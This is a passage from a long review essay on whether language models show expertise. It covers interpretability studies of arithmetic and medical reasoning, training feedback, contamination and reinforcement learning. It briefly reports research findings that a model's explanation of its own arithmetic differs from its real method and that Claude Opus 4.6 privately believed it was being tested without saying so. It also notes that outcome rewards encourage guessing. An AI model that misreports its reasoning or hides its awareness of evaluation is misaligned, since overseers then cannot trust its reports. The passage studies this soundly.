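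If a model's stated confidence predicts at all whether its answer is right, the model has some way to estimate its accuracy, whether or not it has a feeling of fluency. It may only have learned which kinds of cases are hard, which Cash and Oppenheimer think chatbots can do. A better test would repeat the before-and-after comparison on medical cases, with specialists in place of volunteers, to see whether working through a case improves a model's estimate of its own accuracy, as playing the drawing game improved people's estimates of theirs.

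Cash and Oppenheimer expected the gap between chatbots and experts to narrow. They noted in 2024 that computer scientists were already designing models that monitor their own thinking without being prompted.

A well-calibrated model could still do poorly on a script concordance test. For the patient with a cough, it could be rightly unsure of its answer but misjudge how much weight to give a normal oxygen level.

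## What do a model's internal computations show?

A language model is easier to inspect than a doctor's mind, because researchers with full access to the model can record every number it computes on the way to an answer. But it is hard to work out what those numbers mean and which of them the answer depends on.

### Reading activity and changing it

As a model processes text, each unit in its network takes on a value that depends on the text, and these values make up the model's internal activity. Researchers can read information from them, usually with a probe like those that predicted answers from unfinished traces. They can also switch units off, or give them the values they had on a different question, and see whether the answer changes.

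Only an intervention can show that information found by a probe affects the answer. Suppose we could probe the brains of the two doctors who diagnose pneumonia. Both have seen the label on the X-ray showing which machine took it, so a probe might find the machine type in either brain. But if we made both doctors believe that the image came from a fixed machine, only the one who relies on the machine type would change the diagnosis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise notes that probes of models detect correlations rather than causes.

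*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models memorised passages of text, much of the change in their connections occurred in the first layer, which turns words into numbers. Disabling those connections did not remove the passages, although the changes had suggested they were stored there. Disabling about two in every 100,000 of the connections deeper in the network did remove them, and it hardly affected the models' predictions of other text.

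Interventions can mislead too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, and even some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random connections. They compare this to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison in which the effect should be absent.

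### Subtraction by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic when they must answer at once. To find which parts of a model mattered, they gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part at a time with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if the replacement moved the model towards the other problem's answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each middle and later layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer's units, were enough to explain most of the model's success.

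Most of these units followed a narrow rule. One became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and made every number in that range a more likely answer. The simplified example below shows how such rules can together produce the right answer. Each rule gives one point to every answer it favours. The top rule is the one just described, and the other two are made up for illustration.

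| What the rule responds to in 226 − 68 | Answers that get a point |
|---|---|
| The result is roughly 150 to 180 | 150 to 180 |
| The numbers end in 6 and 8 | All numbers ending in 8 |
| The result is roughly 140 to 160 | 140 to 160 |

Only 158 gets three points. The next-highest answers, such as 148, 157 and 168, get two. The model would answer 158 even though no single rule had subtracted 68 from 226. The real model has many more rules, and some add more weight to their answers than others.

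To check that the rules caused the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy remained because other rules still favoured the right answer. The researchers also switched off units for several of the rules that applied to a given problem. As a control, they switched off the same number of units whose rules did not apply, which reduced accuracy far less.

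Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or memorised sums. Many of these heuristics are not shortcuts, because they rely on features that help determine the right answer. For example, when a number ending in 8 is subtracted from one ending in 6, a positive result must end in 8. The weakness lies in how the rules combine. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, it had enough rules for it, but together they gave slightly less support to the right answer.

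The result may not extend to all models. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard for the model to use the digit-by-digit method taught in school. A model that reads each digit separately might learn a different method, and a model that writes a reasoning trace can work through the digits there. The researchers also chose which types of rule to look for, although 91 percent of the most important units fitted at least one type.

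### How Claude adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds numbers. A single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's activity with 30 million "features", many of which stand for one recognisable thing. They traced how the features affected one another, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to test their findings.

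The model computed 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers prompted the model to explain how it got the answer, it generated a different account, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The model described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through separate adjustments that made its answers more accurate. The people who chose stockings by position also gave other reasons for their choices, so a mismatch between explanation and method doesn't by itself count against expertise.

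The feature that added 6 and 9 in "36 + 59" was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model was therefore using the same arithmetic in two very different settings. The doctoral students in Chi and colleagues' study did something similar when they grouped physics problems that looked different but had the same solution.

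The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering Austin, and when the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This two-step reasoning operated alongside what the researchers call "shortcut" reasoning. One answer can thus depend on both, so it may be a mistake to ask which of them produced it.

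### A diagnosis the model did not write down

Lindsey and colleagues traced the same model's computations on a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should check for, and it chose visual disturbances.

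That question makes sense if the patient has preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. The case description never used the word, but features for preeclampsia were active inside the model before it asked the question. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, which could also explain the pain, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

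This is some of the best evidence that a model can use medical knowledge as an expert does. The intervention shows that a likely diagnosis led to the question, much as a physician forms a hypothesis and then looks for a symptom that would support it. In the Johannesburg study, the explanations closely matched the diagnoses, but that match could not show whether the models had used the explanations. The findings that contributed most here, pregnancy and high blood pressure, also belong to the condition itself, unlike the portable X-ray machine, which merely tends to accompany pneumonia.

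But that case used textbook symptoms, and another of the researchers' cases was less clear. A 45-year-old man had been getting breathless for a month and had swollen ankles. The model asked about chest pain, which is a good way to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Features for both conditions were active, but the described symptoms barely contributed to the acute coronary syndrome features. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. They add that in such cases the model seems to use many heuristics at once, some more medically sound than others.

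### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law, or only patterns in the orbits like those Kepler described.

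Researchers trained a small model, with 109 million parameters, on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. To find out what it had learned, they trained it further on a new task and looked at how it generalized to new examples. They chose this method over a probe because several descriptions of a solar system might be readable from the model's activity, and a probe can't show which one the model uses. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn related quantities easily.

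The model did badly at the new task of predicting the force on a planet. The researchers then had a program search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

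One objection is that the force on a planet depends on its mass, which the model could not have learned from the orbit because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the model two true forces from each test orbit, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

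These results are good evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. If the predictions are simply poor, a program that looks for a formula to fit them will probably find a different meaningless one for each sample.

In a similar experiment, researchers trained models on moves from the board game Othello, and the models almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers then trained them to reconstruct the board, the models often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board usually allowed the same moves as the real one. They had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves. Training on Othello moves also helped a model learn to judge which colour had more pieces. It reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the same kind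 of network without that training.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, which a physics student might not guess either.

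*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the open question of why the orbit model failed. The data were probably not the cause. In a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues cite, a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### Separating recall from inference

Experts remember some things and work out others, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for a difference between the two inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question before the model began to answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly need recall, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 69 percentage points above a baseline of always choosing the most common option. The margin was only 18 points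 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, which need more inference. On those two sets, the probes for the other models did little better than the baseline.

This agrees with what Boppana and colleagues found in larger models, whose answers to recall questions could be read early. The contrast was less sharp for Qwen2.5-7B on BioMixQA, another set of recall questions, where the probe gained only 22 points. Wang and colleagues also state that their results show associations, not causation.

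Another of the researchers' measures, the share of values close to zero in the model's lower layers, largely reflected how the questions ended. It arranged 24 sets of questions in an order that seemed meaningful, but most of that order disappeared when the researchers made every question end with the same word.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) changed the activity of a few selected units in Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained for mathematics. The change affected the model's answers to questions that had leaked into its training data but had no systematic effect on its answers to other questions. At least some of the model's recall of leaked answers therefore depended on units that it did not need for other problems.

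According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single pattern of activity governs whether a model reasons or recalls. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that one such pattern can distinguish questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. But the pattern could reflect that a question looks like mathematics even when the model answers it from memory.

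When a model solves a school problem without writing any trace, it may have either worked out the answer silently or remembered it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes using altered versions of the problem, along with rewordings that keep the same meaning, to help tell which.

### When do narrow rules amount to expertise?

Llama3-8B does subtraction with a few thousand units, most of which follow narrow rules. Chess masters, who are considered experts, are thought to recognise tens of thousands of patterns. If a large stock of patterns makes a person an expert, it may make a model one too.

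One view is that a stock of rules amounts to expertise once it is large and accurate enough. Simon's view of intuition as recognition supports this. Chess has no short formula for the best move, and much of medicine may not have one for its decisions either. In such fields, there may be no deeper law to know, and experts differ from beginners in having more rules and more precise ones. A model that kept adding good rules would then become an expert gradually, with no definite threshold.

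The opposing view is that rules become expertise only when something connects them. Larrick and Feiler point out that experts organise their knowledge around causes. Chess masters also think through the consequences of moves they recognise as promising, and can reject a move that looked right at first. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model had nothing comparable. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but this helped it little with a closely related question about the same planets.

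Size alone doesn't show whether a lookup table holds expert knowledge or a shortcut. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries and be useless for 1,000 + 1. A table for adding last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and gives the last digit of any sum of whole numbers. The second table is ten thousand times smaller but contains more of what someone who understands addition knows.

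How the rules work together therefore matters more than how many there are. Narrow rules come closer to expertise when their cues are part of what makes an answer right and the model can use them on problems that look different. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule for 6 and 9 meets both conditions, since it is always true and the model used it to date a journal. The orbit model's near-perfect predictions made it look more knowledgeable than it was. But Kepler also lacked Newton's law, and he was an expert on orbits. Expertise may require only the principles that a person's own field needs. If so, the orbit model's failure at forces shows that it had narrow knowledge rather than none.

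Human experts also notice when a case fits none of their patterns. Lindsey and colleagues report signs of primitive circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the extent of the model's knowledge. When they asked which sport someone called Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definite record of him instead of guessing. Recognising an unfamiliar name is much easier than sensing that a patient's familiar symptoms don't fit together, but it is a first step towards the warning signal that Cash and Oppenheimer thought chatbots lacked.

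### How far the methods reach

Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also traces a network of features that is an imperfect copy of the original model. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that a model can form a diagnosis before choosing which question to ask, but not how often it does.

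Some researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can now understand most individual units in even very large models. One unit in an early image model became a well-known example of hopeless tangling because it responded to both cats and cars, but Cammarata thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. He calls his view a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of leading models' workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be partly right, because researchers could know what a unit responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine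 to produce a diagnosis.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models' mechanisms completely, but this has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards safety research that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Tools that translate internal activity into words are making faster progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe internal activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. Because the training rewards accurate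 reconstruction even if the description is false, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results from another tool, which identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than previous versions did.

With such a tool, a researcher might see whether a model that diagnosed a collapsed lung had also considered a pulmonary embolism. She would still have to suppress or strengthen that idea to find out whether it affected the diagnosis. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so even its raw traces may leave out more of that reasoning.

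## Is training data a form of experience?

A radiologist learns by reading thousands of X-rays and later finding out which patients were ill, while a language model learns mostly from what people have written. Kahneman and Klein held that skilled intuition needs valid cues and an adequate chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Neither condition requires a body or a career, so training could in principle meet both, but whether it does depends on what the feedback is about.

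### Feedback on the next word

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and the training procedure immediately corrects it against what the author wrote. This happens trillions of times, far more than any person gets feedback on anything. But the feedback measures only how well the model predicts the text. If a doctor wrote that a useless treatment had cured a patient, the model does better by predicting the false claim. The treatment's real effect affects training only if someone wrote about that too.

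A case report may describe a patient's symptoms and name the confirmed diagnosis at the end. A model trained to predict that diagnosis from the preceding text is practising diagnosis with immediate feedback. However, doctors write these reports already knowing how the case ended, and they probably leave out findings that turned out not to matter. They also have more reason to publish unusual cases than ordinary ones. A model trained on these reports would therefore learn from cases that are tidier and more unusual than those a hospital doctor sees.

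Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is closer to a person's practice, because the model gets its result within seconds and can try again as often as the developer likes. If the problems are slightly too hard for the model, this resembles deliberate practice. But the model usually gets one score for the whole attempt, while a violin teacher can point out which note was wrong.

A single score can also teach the model to guess, since a lucky guess scores as high as a proof. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how far a model's answer depends on its trace and whether another model can work out the answer from that trace. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either.

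### Mathematics, medicine and forecasting

Mathematics meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Its rules don't change, and a program can check many answers and some complete proofs. Models should therefore come closest to expertise in mathematics, especially if the program checks every step. If it checks only the final answer, we should expect some guessing, which Epoch AI's mathematicians found in o3-mini-high. Models have since solved open problems, which also fits the prediction that they come closest to expertise in this field.

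Medicine has many valid cues, but their strength varies between diseases and hospitals. Feedback is a bigger problem, because a patient's outcome may take years to appear and nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently to compare the results. Developers can reward a model for agreeing with doctors, but then it also learns their mistakes. We should expect models to know the guidelines and recognise typical cases, but to be less reliable when an unusual finding should change the decision. The results on altered cases and laboratory reports broadly fit this expectation, although several of those studies tested no doctors for comparison. Recognising a tumour that a biopsy can confirm should also be easier for a model to learn than choosing a treatment for a frail patient.

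Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition well. It has few stable cues, and each question produces one result, perhaps decades later. Experience did little for Tetlock's forecasters, and a model trained on everything they wrote should not do much better. Developers could get faster feedback by training a model on old questions whose outcomes are known. But the model may have already read about those outcomes, and then the training would reward memory. Cues that worked in the past may also not work again. If a model did forecast distant political events much better than people, it would suggest that people had missed valid cues.

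### Tracing answers to documents

If training works like experience, researchers should be able to find out which parts of its training a model draws on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried this with Cohere's 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple math questions, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. They then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to each answer.

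The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to train the model again without it, but that would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the gradient for the document, a list of numbers that describes how adjusting each connection would change the model's error on that document. The gradient for the answer is g(a), and H describes how those gradients change as the connections change. The score is high if learning the document would adjust the model in a way that also makes the answer more likely.

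For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, other documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps but did not rank as influential, so missing answers do not fully explain the low figures.

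The influential documents for the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. At least one such document ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. This was mostly not true of the factual questions, or of questions that looked similar to the slope questions but needed no reasoning.

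Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and applied them to new numbers, much as a student learns from worked examples. They acknowledge that they examined only a sample of the pretraining data, and that the most influential documents could be too rare to appear in it. They think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers. The mathematics questions were also very easy, so the result may not extend to harder problems.

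Influence functions are only estimates. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested them by training small models of the GPT-2 type with and without the sentences that support a fact. These were mainly sentences that mention both names in the fact, such as Paris and France. If a model knew the fact only when it had seen those sentences, they should rank as influential. At most 35 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names. In the model trained on Wikipedia, one version of the method mostly picked sentences that mentioned only one. The method worked better for some points of grammar, with up to 86 percent of the top ten showing the right construction.

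The lack of answers in Ruis and colleagues' top documents is therefore weak evidence that the models did not use answers. The slope formulas are stronger evidence, since an unreliable method would be unlikely to find the right procedure for nearly every question.

Factual recall may also involve more than retrieval. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting certain facts from Wikipedia, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filter may have missed some of these sentences, but the model probably also inferred some facts from related ones or guessed common answers.

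Models also benefit from being given a procedure. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compares extra text that gives facts, such as definitions and theorems, with extra text that gives procedures for breaking down a problem and checking the solution. Both helped, but the procedures generally helped more.

### The effect of frequency

Models learn to predict likely text, so they may favour a likely answer even when likelihood has nothing to do with the task. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but the model correctly decoded 92 percent of messages when the hidden text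 was most probable and 47 percent when it was least probable.

A human codebreaker would also use plausibility as a cue, and it works for most real messages. It is still a shortcut, because the shift determines the answer whether or not the message makes sense.

The frequency of the task mattered less than in older models. People online often shift letters by 13 places and rarely by 12. The model did about equally well with both shifts on the most probable messages, but did worse with 12 on less probable ones. It also made acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9 percent compared with 100), but used far more tokens. People likewise do familiar tasks quickly and have to think through unfamiliar versions.

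Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, watched a frequency shortcut form and fade during training. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears 211.5 million times in the training data and Brazil only 67.3 million. At many points during training, the researchers fitted a formula to the model's choices:

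P(model chooses the first country) = σ(a + b log(n₁/n₂) + c log(v₁/v₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The two countries appear n₁ and n₂ times in the text seen so far, and their areas are v₁ and v₂. A large b means that the model's answer depends heavily on how often each name has appeared, and a large c means that it depends heavily on area. The term a measures any bias towards the country named first or last in the question.

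Small models trained on ordinary text plus varying amounts of correct comparisons of countries by area started by choosing the more frequently mentioned country, much as people do with the recognition heuristic. When comparisons made up 0.1 percent of the data, the models next chose by position, then by area. At 0.01 percent or less, they kept choosing by position. Evening out how often each country appeared weakened the frequency shortcut, and the models learned to use area sooner.

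The same shortcuts appeared in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. The versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters eventually learned to compare areas, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did. An adequate chance to learn therefore depends on the model as well as the examples. The shortcut still affected the small models late in training, when they were more accurate if the right answer was the country they had seen more often.

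### When experience becomes contamination

Contamination complicates all of this, because a model's training data may include the test question itself. Developers can't easily prevent this. Ruis and colleagues note that many common tests appear in pretraining data and that searches for matching wording miss rephrased questions, which can still affect scores. They add that their own results don't rule out recall in other cases, since a model can memorise a leaked answer that appears often enough.

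Human experts have also seen many past cases, and we count that as experience, but they differ from models in what they carry over to new cases. Chase and Simon's chess master did not need to have seen a particular game, whereas the models that had best memorized a riddle were less likely to solve an altered version of it. Exposure to a question is useful experience if it helps with related questions, and contamination if it helps only with that question or makes related ones harder.

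### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval could explain many of these effects. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed many examples of what solutions look like and assembles a plausible new one from similar material, rather than looking up a stored answer. The trace adds text to the problem that makes a good match more likely.

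If Kambhampati is right, accuracy should fall as problems become less like the training data, and models should often give the familiar answer to a problem even after a decisive detail has changed. Both happen, though not always. Models should also improve fastest in mathematics and programming, because automatic checks let developers reward steps that lead to correct results. They have, but Kahneman and Klein's account predicts this too, so it doesn't favour his explanation over theirs.

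*Thinking to Recall* (2026) supports the idea that a trace can help a model recall facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered considerably better when given only the related facts extracted from its traces than when given dummy versions of the same prompts. The content mattered here, which fits Kambhampati's remark that related words may help, but not the stronger view that any words will do.

Experts also rely on recognition, so retrieval alone can't distinguish them from models. The physicists Chi and colleagues tested recognised which law would solve a problem, even when the problem looked unfamiliar. Klein's fire commanders imagined carrying out the action that came to mind before they ordered it. Approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati describes it, depends on whatever similarities training has captured, and the model doesn't have to check that the retrieved steps suit the case. But training could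 capture similarities of principle as well as appearance, and the more it did, the more retrieval would resemble expert recognition.

If a model answers a slope question by retrieving the method and applying it correctly to new numbers, it is hard to say what knowing the method would add. The hypothesis is easiest to test where it implies a limit on what the model can do, as with puzzles that are made longer or given new rules.

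Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He also thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell partly agrees. She pointed out that scientists use AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without knowing which statistical associations it relies on. But she wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them when answers are hard to check, as they often are in medicine.

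### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Practice makes people better at what they can already do, and sometimes lets them do things they couldn't do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning on checkable answers has so far done only the former. They compared models before and after this training by the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, called pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

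pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems with 128 attempts before the training than after it. Because a model with many attempts might guess the right answer, Yue and colleagues read the traces for 25 school problems that the original model had rarely solved. It had written at least one correct derivation for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which means training on a stronger model's traces, could add abilities that the original model lacked.

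*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning might get stuck. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reward, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its current ability. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure to get past this point.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to settle the dispute by controlling all of their models' training. The 100-million-parameter models learned from artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations, and a solution counted only if every step was right. More training on problems in that range improved the models' first attempts but not their chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on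 problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised that chance both on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. Training on problems that were much too hard worked less well.

Reinforcement learning also carried a skill over to a new setting only if the models had seen enough of that setting in pretraining. Some problems had the same arithmetic but a different setting, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. The skill didn't carry over when the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1 percent. At 1 percent it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although those pretraining examples needed only two.

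These results suggest that Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because pretraining had already covered the mathematics and programming they tested. The results also match the advice to practise just beyond one's current skill. But the experiments used tiny models and artificial problems, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to commercial models.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which token choices reinforcement learning changes. The training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4 percent of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain.

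Part of the gain came from the first word. When the researchers made the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, its accuracy rose to 13.2 percent. The later choices mattered more. In one problem, the original model counted two groups of solutions without noticing that they overlapped, while the combined version checked for the overlap. The gain also depended on the particular tokens, since accuracy was only 14.7 percent when the original model supplied its own first choice at the points of disagreement.

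Four percent of a solution with about 6,200 tokens is about 250 choices, and each affects everything the model writes next. Similarly, de Groot's chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. Changing a few decisions could therefore greatly improve skill.

Ericsson's definition of expertise requires superior, reproducible performance. A student who solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is not an expert on it, even if that solution is perfect. If training makes the student succeed nearly every time, it has created expertise, whether or not it has added a new way of reasoning. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with treating reinforcement learning as practice. It is stronger evidence against the hope that such practice will take models far beyond what they learned from people.

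### Skill that outlasts the trace

As people practise, they often stop needing to work through each step. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, report something similar in models they trained on programming, school arithmetic and common-sense questions. The traces grew longer as the models improved, then became shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. The trained models reportedly kept their performance even with the traces turned off. Singh and colleagues compare this with a theory in which learners first rely on conscious effort and later use the skill without it.

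The evidence for this comparison is thin, though the idea is attractive. The paper gives no figures in its text for accuracy without the trace, and the models listed in its methods differ from those in its results. It also doesn't describe separate test questions for the subject a model had practised, so the models might have memorised answers rather than made a skill automatic. Testing them on new questions of the same kind would show which happened.

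The models also got worse at the other two subjects as their traces became shorter, which is less like human learning. A doctor who gets faster at reading X-rays doesn't usually forget arithmetic. As the answers improved, the steps in the traces were also less often correct and complete. Experts leave out steps too, so a shorter trace could reflect greater skill, but greater skill can't explain false steps.

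### Can text carry tacit knowledge?

Some expert knowledge may never reach the training data because experts can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. A journalist who has spent years talking to radiologists might discuss X-rays convincingly without being able to read one.

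The distinction between doing something and talking about it applies unevenly to language models. A model that writes a valid proof has done mathematics, but a model that explains how to examine a painful abdomen has not examined anyone. When people do a kind of work entirely in writing, the written record shows the skill itself as well as what experts say about it.

Tutoring by text message is work of this kind. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o read 320 short conversations in which a child had made a math mistake. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The model then wrote a guide to how experts respond. The researchers compared this guide with a three-step guide from an earlier study that included interviews with four expert tutors.

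People with no experience tutoring mathematics, in groups of 85 to 99, studied one of the guides or none and replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were, and the researchers compared the average with the experts' scores.

| Guide given to novices | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
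| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices who used the unrestricted guide from the conversations scored about the same as the experts, and significantly better than novices who used the guide from the interviews. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to keep to three steps, so some of it may have come from the guide being longer and more explicit rather than from knowledge the experts had been unable to express.

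The improvement over the interview guide was also mainly in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. One of the eight steps told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job". Experts could surely have explained that step if asked. The scoring is another weakness. Experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in a fairly similar order to GPT-4o overall (a correlation of 0.71), but agreed with it less on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether the children would have learned more.

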